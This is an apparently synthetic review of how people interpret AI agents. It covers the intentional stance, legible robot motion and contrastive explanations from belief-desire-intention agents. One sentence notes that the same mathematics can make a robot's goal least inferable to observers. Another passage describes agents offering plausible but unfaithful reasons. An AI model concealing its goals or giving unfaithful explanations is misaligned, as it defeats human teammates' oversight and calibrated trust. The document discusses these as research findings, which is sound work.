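# Transparent and explainable AI agents: how human teammates come to understand what an agent does and says

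## Why an AI agent's behaviour and messages can be read, and where the reading fails

A transparent AI agent gives the people who work with it information about its state, goals, plans or limits. An explainable agent also clarifies that information, usually in answer to a question such as why it did one thing and not another. Both matter most in human-agent teams, where at least one person and one agent work towards a common goal, as when a fire crew searches a building with a robot. The people in such a team have to work out what the agent is trying to do from its behaviour and its messages.

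An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses walls, dirt and its battery charge, and it drives, turns or returns to its dock. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. An engineer can write the policy by hand ("if the battery is low, go to the dock"), or the agent can learn it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. A vacuum cleaner might gain a point for each patch of dirt it picks up and lose one for each collision. A model-free policy is one that an agent learns this way without a separate model for predicting how its surroundings will respond. The agent learns which actions tend to bring reward in which situations, and nobody programs it to look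 ahead.

People who watch a robot vacuum cleaner seldom talk about its policy. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) gives the example of someone exclaiming that the vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen, and adds that people may also ascribe beliefs to such a system and assume that it will act rationally on them. The remark about the kitchen is imprecise, but it is good enough for predicting what the machine will do. The machine's route depends on what its sensors register and what its policy favours, so it is evidence about both. Someone who sees the machine pass two clean rooms and turn into a third can guess that it has registered dirt there and will stay a while. Colleagues read one another in much the same way. A cook who sees another reach for the oven gloves clears a space on the counter without either of them speaking.

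### The intentional stance

The best-known analysis of this habit is Dennett's (1971) *Intentional Systems*, which distinguishes three ways for a person playing chess against a computer to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the machine's electrical state through the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of his day were already too complex to predict in either way, even for the people who wrote them. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the program is well designed for winning, works out the best move given the rules, the position and the information the machine has, and expects that move.

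The same method works for animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, even people who have never studied mice know which way it will run. They need only assume that the mouse believes the cat is at one hole and the cheese is at the other, and that it wants to avoid the cat and eat the cheese.

Dennett calls something an intentional system if someone can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He does not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. People choose a stance for practical reasons. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its programmer the design stance, and its repairman the physical stance. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that a person who ascribes beliefs to a robot need not think those beliefs exist, and that few experiments have tried to find out whether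 people do think so.

Anyone can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it closes its switch because it perceives a cold room, wants a warm one and thinks the switch will help. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for when such a description adds something. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. "It is looking for food" shows what these episodes have in common, which a description of the animal's physiology would not, and supports predictions that the physiology does not. A thermostat does one thing in response to one input, so describing its wants adds nothing to the wiring diagram. A rescue robot that climbs, digs, calls out and waits is much closer to the animal.

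Dennett himself describes a weakness in the method. An observer can infer a belief from an action only by assuming a desire, and a desire only by assuming a belief. A mouse that runs towards a cat may not have seen it or may not fear cats, and one run is not enough to tell which. With animals, natural selection gives the observer some basis for assuming desires, since creatures that survive must mostly pursue what keeps them alive. With a machine, the observer has to rely on what they know about its designers' purpose. When a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the other party knows ("he can't have heard me") and doubt its rationality only late. That order is sensible with people, but a vacuum cleaner that hits the same chair leg ten times may have a broken bumper, and on Dennett's account only the physical stance can predict a breakdown.

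### How people explain what robots do

Psychologists have collected the explanations that people give. Much of the robotics literature follows Bertram Malle's account of everyday explanation, in which people explain intentional acts with reasons and unintended events with mere causes. Someone might say that a woman crossed the street because she wanted coffee, which is a reason, or that she stumbled because the kerb was icy, which is a cause. A reason can be a belief or a desire, and a speaker may state it with a mental verb ("because she thought the shop was open") or without one ("because the shop was open"). *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate by Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to what someone intended.

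*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) examines whether people explain robot behaviour in the same way as human behaviour. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (Thellman and de Graaf) summarises this and related research as showing that people spontaneously apply the same explanatory tools to robots as to humans. De Graaf and Malle had earlier concluded that because people assign humanlike traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the same terms, a point the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also takes up. A robot should therefore explain its intentional actions by giving reasons, in the language of belief and desire. A printout of its decision tree may help an engineer trace a fault, but most people would not accept it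 as an answer to "why did you do that?"

The same readiness leads people to credit robots with too much. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot. A person distracted the robot and, while it looked away, moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. When explaining what the robot did next, 19% of participants said it believed the human was deceiving it. That is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's mind, and the researchers argue that robots mostly act on first-order beliefs about objects around them. The participants who ascribed the second-order belief were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources. Most participants did not ascribe this belief, and the result is a correlation, since participants' own explanations determined which group they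 were in. Still, it suggests that a wrong idea of what a robot knows can affect how people deal with it.

People also make the opposite mistake. In the Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology, a character leaves the room, someone moves her marble, and the participant has to predict where she will look for it when she returns. The right answer is the original place, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Adults normally find this trivial, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) found that some answered incorrectly when a robot took the character's role.

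### When nothing inside the agent corresponds to the goal

In all these cases the observer picks the wrong belief. An agent may also contain nothing that functions as a goal or a plan. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a method for explaining opaque agents, follows the usual definition of an intention as a state of affairs that an agent aims at and commits to. Commitment is the harder condition to meet. A person who sets out for the kitchen and finds the hallway blocked looks for another way round. A vacuum cleaner with a learned policy can behave the same way until it reaches the blocked hallway, but it computes its next move from its present situation, and that move may be to turn and clean the bedroom.

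Yau and colleagues express this worry mathematically. Many reinforcement-learning agents store a single number, *Q(s, a)*, for each situation *s* and action *a*. It is the total reward to expect after taking *a* in *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The agent chooses the action with the highest number, but that number doesn't show which future events would produce the reward. In the example their proof uses, an agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to one further choice, worth 2 points if the agent chooses well and 1 if it chooses badly. A fully trained agent values the starting point at 2 whichever branch it is going to take, so nobody can infer the route from that value.

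Yau and colleagues conclude from this that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcome after training. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it depends on a tie between equally good routes and on an observer who sees only the agent's values. Anyone who can also run the agent in a simulator will see which route it takes. But a simulation shows what happens when the agent acts, which may differ from the experience that shaped its values during training.

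Their remedy is to keep a second record while the agent learns. Each time the algorithm updates *Q*, it makes a matching update to a table *H*, which holds the number of (discounted) future visits that the agent's estimates imply for every combination of situation and action. If *R* lists the reward for each combination, then

*Q(s, a)* = the sum, over all combinations, of expected visits in *H(s, a)* × reward in *R*.

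The equality is exact when both tables start from zero. It does not hold for neural networks, which start from random numbers, but Yau and colleagues report that the method still gave useful results on standard test problems. In one of these, blackjack, they trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped drawing cards too early. The record showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, so the fault was in its beliefs and not its desires. A spectator would call the agent cautious but could not tell from its play which of the two was the cause.

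A model-free agent may still have plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined DRC, a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that look for a given concept in a neural network's internal activity, and found representations of where the agent's actions would lead over the longer term. Because probes show only that information is present, the researchers then altered those representations and observed the effect on the agent's moves, which showed that the agent uses them. Extra computing time also improved the agent's play, as one would expect of a planner. The result covers only one kind of agent in one puzzle. Still, it shows that the label "model-free" does not tell us whether an agent plans, so finding out requires examining the agent.

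Some philosophers doubt that a machine's explanations could amount to reasons in the ordinary sense. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. Oversleeping is a reason why a student missed the lecture, but it is not her reason for missing it, since she never decided to. A robot's programming and surroundings supply reasons why it behaves as it does. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current techniques for explaining machine-learning classifiers do not give a model's reasons either, on any of the main accounts of reason explanation. This argument concerns classifiers, though, and seems harder to apply to a Sokoban agent whose moves follow from an identifiable plan.

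An agent with a plan and an agent with well-tuned habits will do the same things as long as conditions stay familiar. Dennett could answer that the difference doesn't matter to prediction, and in those conditions he would be right. But the two agents behave differently when something unexpected happens, such as a blocked hallway, and that is often when a teammate most needs to predict what the agent will do.

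### Behaviour and messages

When an agent only acts, people have to infer everything from its actions. An agent can also communicate deliberately, by sending signals meant to inform. The form in which a message reaches a person is its modality. A rescue robot can post text in a chat window, a drone can speak a warning through a headset to a firefighter whose eyes are busy, and a display can draw the planned route on a map. A vibrating handle can alert an operator who can neither look nor listen. Movement can serve as both action and deliberate communication. A robot arm moves to do its job, but it can also exaggerate the curve of its reach so that a person sees sooner which object it is going for. Roboticists have expressed the person's inference as a formula.

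An agent's behaviour comes straight from its policy, but it is ambiguous, and some facts never show in it. Rodriguez, Logan and Thangarajah (2026), in *Towards AI-Sympathy Using Agents*, imagine a drone whose sensors lose accuracy in the dust of a collapsing building. The drone may fly just as it did before, so the crew will learn that its detections have become unreliable only if it sends an alert. Messages can state such facts precisely, but the component that composes them may have no access to whatever produced the action. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour, but a message may instead offer a merely plausible reason, one that would have made sense and can sound just as good.

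### Transparency, explainability, interpretability, understandability

Researchers have used "transparency", "explainability", "interpretability" and "understandability" almost interchangeably. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, collects published definitions and finds that each of the four has been defined as how understandable the system is to people. In Verhagen's own framework, transparency and explainability are things the system does. Transparency is disclosing information, and explainability is clarifying that information by connecting it to causes and to other things the system knows or pursues. Designers can build in and vary both. Interpretability is how far a person can make sense of disclosed information for herself, and understandability is how far she knows what it means and how it fits together. These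 two depend on her prior knowledge, so researchers have to measure them.

In Verhagen's running example, a robot and a firefighter are searching a damaged house, and the robot sends the message that they should search the kitchen. This message provides transparency because it lets the firefighter interpret the robot. She supposes that it has detected something urgent, but the kitchen could just as well be next on its list. The robot then adds that its sensors show two trapped people there. This provides explainability because she now understands the decision from the perception that led to it.

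Verhagen assumes that disclosure alone lets the human teammate overrule the robot ("no, the basement") or direct it ("you go in first"), but that she needs clarification as well to dispute the robot's reasoning, check that it makes sense, predict the robot's next choice or trace a decision to its cause. He wants experiments to test these assumptions. He also notes that the framework leaves out people who wrongly believe they understand the system. This omission is serious because a plausible but unfaithful explanation produces such people, and researchers who use a questionnaire to have them rate their own understanding of the robot will count the explanation as a success.

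### What a teammate needs

Over many such exchanges, the firefighter forms a mental model of the robot, a working idea of how it behaves that she uses to predict it. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening now, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. She may have an excellent mental model of the robot and still not know, in thick smoke, that it has turned back. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the case at hand, so when dust degrades the drone's sensors, the crew should trust its detections less for as long as the dust lasts. Too much trust leads to overreliance, where the crew follows the agent when it is wrong, while too little leads the crew to ignore good warnings.

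Someone using a tool such as a route planner has to judge whether the route is good, but can usually stop to check. A teammate's next action depends on what the agent does next, which Verhagen and others call interdependence. It comes in degrees. Two searchers may cover separate floors and combine their results, one may have to wait for the other to clear a door, they may take turns at a task, or they may have to lift a beam together. The more interdependent they are, the more each must be able to observe, predict and direct the other while there is still time to adjust. Rodriguez and colleagues add that a team also needs to settle who decides what. All this communication takes attention, so it can raise workload, the mental effort a task demands, which researchers often measure with the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

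Verhagen and his co-authors tested how a robot's communication and its interdependence with a human partner interact. In an online experiment, 72 participants carried out two simulated search-and-rescue tasks with a virtual robot. The partners depended heavily on each other in one task and much less in the other. The robot either stayed silent, was transparent, was explainable, or adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance. Participants trusted and understood the robots that communicated more than the silent one, with no sign of extra workload. When interdependence was high, only the explainable robot improved situation awareness over the silent one. High interdependence also lowered trust and team performance and raised workload. Explanations made people rely more on the robot, which is beneficial only when the robot is reliable. The participants were laypeople working with a rule-based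 agent in a two-dimensional grid.

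## A robot arm whose movement shows its goal

A robot arm and a person are clearing a table together, and two cups remain. If the person can tell early which cup the arm is reaching for, she can take the other one instead of waiting until the arm has almost arrived. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Siddhartha Srinivasa and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began publishing on how a robot could plan its reach so that a person can tell its goal early from the movement alone.

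*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Motion is legible when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly for a reader, but they aren't expected to do so in a diary.

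A direct reach is both predictable and legible when the cups are far apart. If they are close together, the first half of a direct reach looks much the same whichever cup the arm is reaching for. An arm that swings wide, away from the other cup, moves less predictably, but the observer can identify its goal sooner.

### From a movement to a goal

To plan a legible reach, the robot needs a model of what the observer will conclude from each part of it. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the principle of rational action, the idea in psychology that people expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently. They assign each possible path a number, called its cost, which is lower for more efficient paths. In most of their examples, the cost is the squared speed of the movement, added up over time. Since every movement has to finish in the same time, a roundabout path requires more speed and has a higher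 cost. The lowest-cost path is a smooth, direct reach.

The model observer then compares the possible goals using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

*P(goal | path so far)* ∝ *P(goal)* × exp(−extra cost)

where

extra cost = cost of the path so far + cheapest remaining cost to that goal − cheapest cost from the start to that goal.

*P(goal)* is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before the arm moved. The extra cost measures how much of a detour the arm has made if it is heading for that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

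The exponential comes from the assumption that observers most expect the lowest-cost path and consider other paths exponentially less likely as their cost rises. The probability of a partial path, given a goal, is then the share of all paths to that goal that begin with it, with lower-cost paths weighted more heavily. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total from its lowest-cost path.

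Suppose that the arm is going for the right-hand cup and that the observer starts out thinking the two cups equally likely. Early in the movement, the figures might look like this:

| | Extra cost if going right | Extra cost if going left | exp(−extra cost), right | exp(−extra cost), left | Probability of right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

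The direct path lets the observer guess the goal only slightly better than chance. The exaggerated path is slightly inefficient for reaching the right-hand cup but would be very inefficient for reaching the left-hand one, so she favors the right-hand cup. With equal priors, her estimate depends only on the difference between the two extra costs, which exaggeration increases from 0.2 to 1.0. If she had initially thought the left-hand cup three times as likely, the same exaggerated movement would raise the probability of the right-hand cup only to 0.48.

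A single moment doesn't determine how legible the whole movement is. The legibility score is therefore a weighted average of the probability of the true goal over the whole path:

legibility = ∫ *P(true goal | path up to time t)* *f(t)* d*t* ÷ ∫ *f(t)* d*t*

The weight *f(t)*, which could simply be the time remaining, is largest at the start and shrinks as the movement goes on. Early certainty counts for more because any reach makes its goal obvious by the end. For example, suppose the weights at three moments are 3, 2 and 1. A direct path that gives the right-hand cup probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 scores 0.67. An exaggerated path that gives it probabilities of 0.73, 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.82, although the observer ends up equally sure.

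### How far to exaggerate

The planner starts with the predictable path and changes it in small steps that each raise the legibility score, gradually bending it away from the other cup. Animators have long used exaggeration to make a character's intention clear. This planner exaggerates because doing so raises the score, although nobody programmed it to exaggerate. The bend grows when the cups are closer together. It vanishes when the goal is the middle one of three objects in a row, because a swing to either side would suggest that the arm was reaching for a neighbouring object. Movement may therefore not be enough to show the goal in a crowded scene.

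The formula also divides all the probability among the listed goals and leaves none for the possibility that the arm is going for none of them. Dragan and Srinivasa found this flaw when they ran the planner in *Generating Legible Motion*. Extra costs of 10 and 14 would give the true goal a probability of 0.98, even though a real observer might think the arm had broken. In simple scenes with two goals, the planner can therefore keep improving its score by swinging the arm further out. Dragan and Srinivasa stop this by capping the path's total cost. They call this limit a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only within it.

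Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven levels of the cap with online participants, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each participant watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing. Scores rose with the cap until it reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall at the highest cap, 320. They didn't, apparently because people either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the test missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw it under a cap of 40 were more confident in the right answer than those who saw it under a cap of 320, who were more inclined to think the dot was going for neither goal.

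The right amount of exaggeration depends on the scene, so a fixed setting will sometimes be too much or too little. Newer planners use diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises methods that produce only a single, maximally legible path. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier diffusion planner for ignoring how ambiguous the scene was and needing someone to set the strength of the effect by hand.

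### What observers expect of a robot

The calculation depends on the cost function, the designer's guess about what people regard as efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this guess in an online experiment with 432 participants. They showed videos of a dot, a person and HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, each reaching for one of two nearby objects along a predictable or a legible path. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video when they knew the goal.

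Participants identified the goal better on the legible paths, with an average score of 6.75 against 5.73 on the predictable ones. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The effect was small, and weaker for the human reach than for the dot and the robot. For the dot and the person, participants also found the path meant to be predictable closer to what they had expected, but for HERB they did not. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and all five described different movements or gave different reasons. One thought its hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

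These answers weaken the idea that a robot needs only to move efficiently for people to infer its goal. Observers have to know what is efficient for that body, and most people have never seen a machine like HERB reach for anything. A robot could learn the cost function from demonstrations by the person it works with, or people could get used to the way it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa think both are worth pursuing, but report that familiarity had limited benefit in their early tests, especially with less natural movements.

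Even with the right cost function, the observer may not see the movement as the planner models it. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier planners assumed an observer who knows the robot's full configuration at every moment. A person sees the arm from one side of the table, and from there she may not see that it is swinging towards her. The planner also needs the lowest remaining cost from every point to every goal. A formula gives this cost for direct reaches in open space, but with obstacles and many joints the robot has to approximate it. A planner that optimises for legibility may also steer the arm closer to an obstacle than people would expect, to make clear which of two goals the arm is reaching for.

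### Making tea with a robot

In these studies people watched videos and had no other task. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of several coloured cups, and the participant needed to know which one to gather the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The robot did not depend on the participant.

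Each participant worked with predictable, legible and functional motion, in a sequence that varied between participants. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but is planned without considering an observer. Its planner builds a path from random samples, so the arm may twist or seem to head for the wrong cup. All three motions took the same amount of time. Each round had four orders, and the third was the main test because its two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot.

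The main measure was coordination time, the time from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, as the theory predicts.

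Total task time improved less. It was lower with legible than with predictable motion for 15 participants, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Videos showed that some people who had identified the cup early then hesitated and looked back at the arm to check. Twelve participants preferred legible motion overall, but their ratings of fluency, trust and safety did not differ significantly between the two. Functional motion was rated worse than both on every measure, but the comparison was biased against it because the researchers had generated several functional paths and deliberately chosen the least legible.

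Participants also did not clearly distinguish legible from predictable motion in their ratings. Those who found a motion easy to read also said they would have expected it, and the two ratings correlated at 0.91. Some called the legible reach direct and the truly direct one inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected people were rationalising whichever motion had helped them. In an online follow-up, 16 people said which reach matched their expectation, without having to guess a goal, and chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. A questionnaire given after a joint task may therefore be a poor way to find out what people expected beforehand.

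People also read purpose into the functional motion, though its odd turns came from random sampling. Some said the robot was searching, had its own agenda, or had tricked them, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three.

### Correcting the arm

A supervisor has to judge where the arm is going and whether it should go there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it onto the right course when they thought it necessary. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. When it moved illegibly, it headed first for holes other than its target. Without correction, it would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of 64 trials. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

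Participants tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected people to trust a competent robot too much and miss its errors. When the motion was legible or predictable, participants were also more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot than by the incompetent one. The arm's record thus affected how people responded to a movement, even when the movement was readable. A robot that treats every correction as a sign of error and every lack of correction as approval would therefore learn incorrectly from people's feedback.

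### When the observer is moving too

In a corridor, a person coming towards a robot usually knows where it is going, but she needs to know whether it will pass on her left or her right. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared signalling the robot's destination with signalling its passing side. In a laboratory hallway two metres wide, 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on easels while a wheeled robot travelled the opposite way. The robot ran five programs in turn. One made its destination legible, and one made no attempt at legibility. The other three signalled a passing side, which was fixed at random beforehand in one program and adapted to the person's movements in the other two.

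Making the destination legible did not help. It scored 4.62 on a nine-point scale of competence, not significantly different from the 5.05 for no legibility, while each of the adaptive programs scored about 5.7. People also walked more smoothly with all three passing-side programs than with no legibility or a legible destination. The researchers later calculated when the person and robot were safely set to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. This happened between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds before their closest point with the passing-side programs, 0.28 seconds before it with no legibility, and 0.08 seconds before it with a legible destination.

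The formula explains the failure and shows that choosing what counts as a goal matters as much as choosing the path. A robot that drives straight down a hallway is already taking the efficient path to one end and moving away from the other, so its predictable path is also the most legible one. The formula did not help show which side the robot would pass on, because the list of goals did not include the passing side.

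The adaptive programs also did more to get out of people's way, which may explain some of their advantage. The program with the random fixed side is a better test of signalling, since it often passed on the unconventional side and still settled encounters earlier than the programs that gave no such signal. But participants rated it no more competent than the robot without legibility. The participants were mostly young people from a university, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second.

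Goyal and colleagues also account for inattention by dividing each cost in the formula by a number that grows as the observer becomes more distracted. If that number were 5 in the two-cup example, the value for the right-hand cup after an exaggerated reach would fall back to 0.55, the same as after a direct reach with an attentive observer. In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Unlike the first group, they did not rate the programs differently, but they still accelerated less with one of the adaptive programs than with no legibility, and encounters were settled sooner with both adaptive programs. The researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the size of the benefit. People may adjust their steps to a robot's movement without noticing that it has helped them, in which case a survey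 would miss the effect.

In all these cases the robot shows its own goal. When a person steers an arm and the robot assists, the goal is the person's and the robot has to guess it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses legible motion to show which object the robot has guessed the person wants. The amount of control the robot takes over shows how confident it is in that guess. The same mathematics can also conceal a goal, because a planner that can find the path that makes the true goal most probable to an observer can also find the path that makes it least probable. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) explores this use in scenes with several observers.

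## An agent built from beliefs, goals and plans that answers why

A legible reach shows a person which cup a robot is going for, but not why. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can often explain why from its own records, because its program chooses each action by consulting explicit lists of what the agent takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has already decided to do.

The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have a role of their own in human reasoning and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe an architecture that stores the three separately. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which may be out of date or wrong. Desires are its objectives, some of which may conflict. Intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. A program could behave the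 same way without separate stores, but Rao and Georgeff kept them partly because they help when the system has to communicate with people.

The programmer also writes a library of plans. Each plan names the event or goal that triggers it, the conditions under which the agent may use it, and the steps to take, which can be actions or smaller goals. The agent then repeats the same cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs and goals from what it has just sensed.
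2. It looks for plans that serve a current goal and whose conditions hold, according to its beliefs.
3. It picks one of these plans and adds it to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention. If that step is a smaller goal, it looks for a plan for that goal in turn.

It also drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

Intentions save the agent from reconsidering everything at each step, which would be too slow in a changing world. Rao and Georgeff give the example of OASIS, an air-traffic system that was being tested at Sydney airport. The agent that decided the landing order kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed, or until it believed that the next one could not make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it start again. The robot vacuum cleaner lacked this commitment at the blocked hallway. A BDI agent in its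 place would still have the kitchen recorded as its goal and could look for another route.

### Where to get coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee in an office building. Its goals and plans form a tree, with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom:

- **Get coffee**, in one of three ways:
  - **From the kitchen**, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card (its own if it has one, or a colleague's if a colleague is available), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
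  - **From Ann's office**, if Ann is there. The agent goes to the office, gets a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
  - **From the shop**, if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

Suppose that the agent has its own card and some money, that a colleague could lend it a card, and that Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks why it fetched its own card.

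Winikoff's algorithm answers why-questions by collecting desires, beliefs and valuings, three types of reason from Malle's account of everyday explanation. A valuing expresses liking or preference.

The algorithm finds the desires by climbing the tree from the action and listing the goals above it. It skips any goal that only required a choice between options, because the chosen option is more informative. "I want kitchen coffee" implies "I want coffee". In this example, the only desire left is to get kitchen coffee.

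The beliefs include whatever made the action possible, in this case that the agent had its own card and that a staff card was available. They also include whatever ruled out an alternative, here that Ann was not in her office.

The valuings come from alternatives the agent could have taken but didn't. For example, it could have borrowed a card or gone to the shop but did neither, so it preferred its own card and the kitchen.

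The full answer therefore has six reasons: one desire, three beliefs and two preferences. All six are correct, but a person who only wanted to know why the agent hadn't borrowed a card would have to pick out the relevant ones.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. A contrastive question names the alternative, as in "Why did you do X instead of Y?" Philosophers call X the fact and Y the foil. DARPA, the American military's research agency, listed "why not something else?" among the questions an explainable system should answer.

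Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the agent's action and the foil separate. Any goal or condition above that point applies to both, so it cannot explain why the agent took one rather than the other. The algorithm also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about an action had no difficulty with what came before it.

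If the question is "why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing one?", the paths separate at the goal of getting a card. The explanation leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one.

How much a foil shortens the answer depends on the question. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree and the same rules return all six reasons, including that Ann was out, which has nothing to do with the shop. When a person doesn't name a foil, the algorithm considers every action the agent could have started with instead, and keeps any reason that would appear in at least one of the resulting answers.

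Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive answers for every action and every possible foil. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing with it.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

These answers can be faithful because the reasons in them are the same data the agent used to select its action. Ann's absence appears in the full answer because the office plan requires her to be there and the agent believed she wasn't. If the agent had believed she was in, both its options and its explanation would have been different. A faithful reason can still be false. If Ann was at her desk and a sensor missed her, "Ann was not in her office" is still the agent's actual reason for ruling out that plan, and the listener can learn from it what to correct.

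The preferences an agent reports are less reliable. When two plans are both usable, Winikoff's basic algorithm infers that the agent preferred the one it took. But the agent may simply have taken the first usable plan in its library, and "I prefer the kitchen" would then be a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The tree has a separate label for choices made in a fixed order, and the algorithm reports no preference for those, so the answer is faithful only if the programmer has labelled the choice correctly. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the method that attaches the quality, cost and distance of each coffee source to the tree. The agent can then say which of these decided its choice, provided that it actually used them to choose.

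Davies and Esfandiari's method in *Ex-Plan* has the same problem. It answers contrastive questions from a log of what the agent did. In one example, a household robot orders more beer when its owner expected it to take one from the fridge. The method finds the plan that produced the order and the most similar plan that would have fetched a beer, then compares their conditions. Fetching a beer required the fridge to contain one. The method searches back through the log for when that condition failed, and finds that the robot deleted its belief about beer in the fridge when it reached the fridge. This gives the owner both a reason and an event to check. But if both plans had been usable, the log would also have to record why the agent picked one of them. Davies and Esfandiari tested the method on three simulated scenarios, without human participants.

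People seem to like explanations that give preferences best, but preferences are the hardest reasons to verify. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of where an agent had gone for coffee. A concrete comparison with the other coffee sources and a combination of preferences and beliefs ranked highest, above an explanation that gave only the agent's goal and the belief that made its action possible. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, again found that people favoured explanations with preferences. They also found that explanations with a single reason were too short.

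### A survey of full, short and missing explanations

Winikoff tested the contrastive answers in an online survey. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. He randomly assigned each participant to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end of the survey, all participants saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust.

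| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
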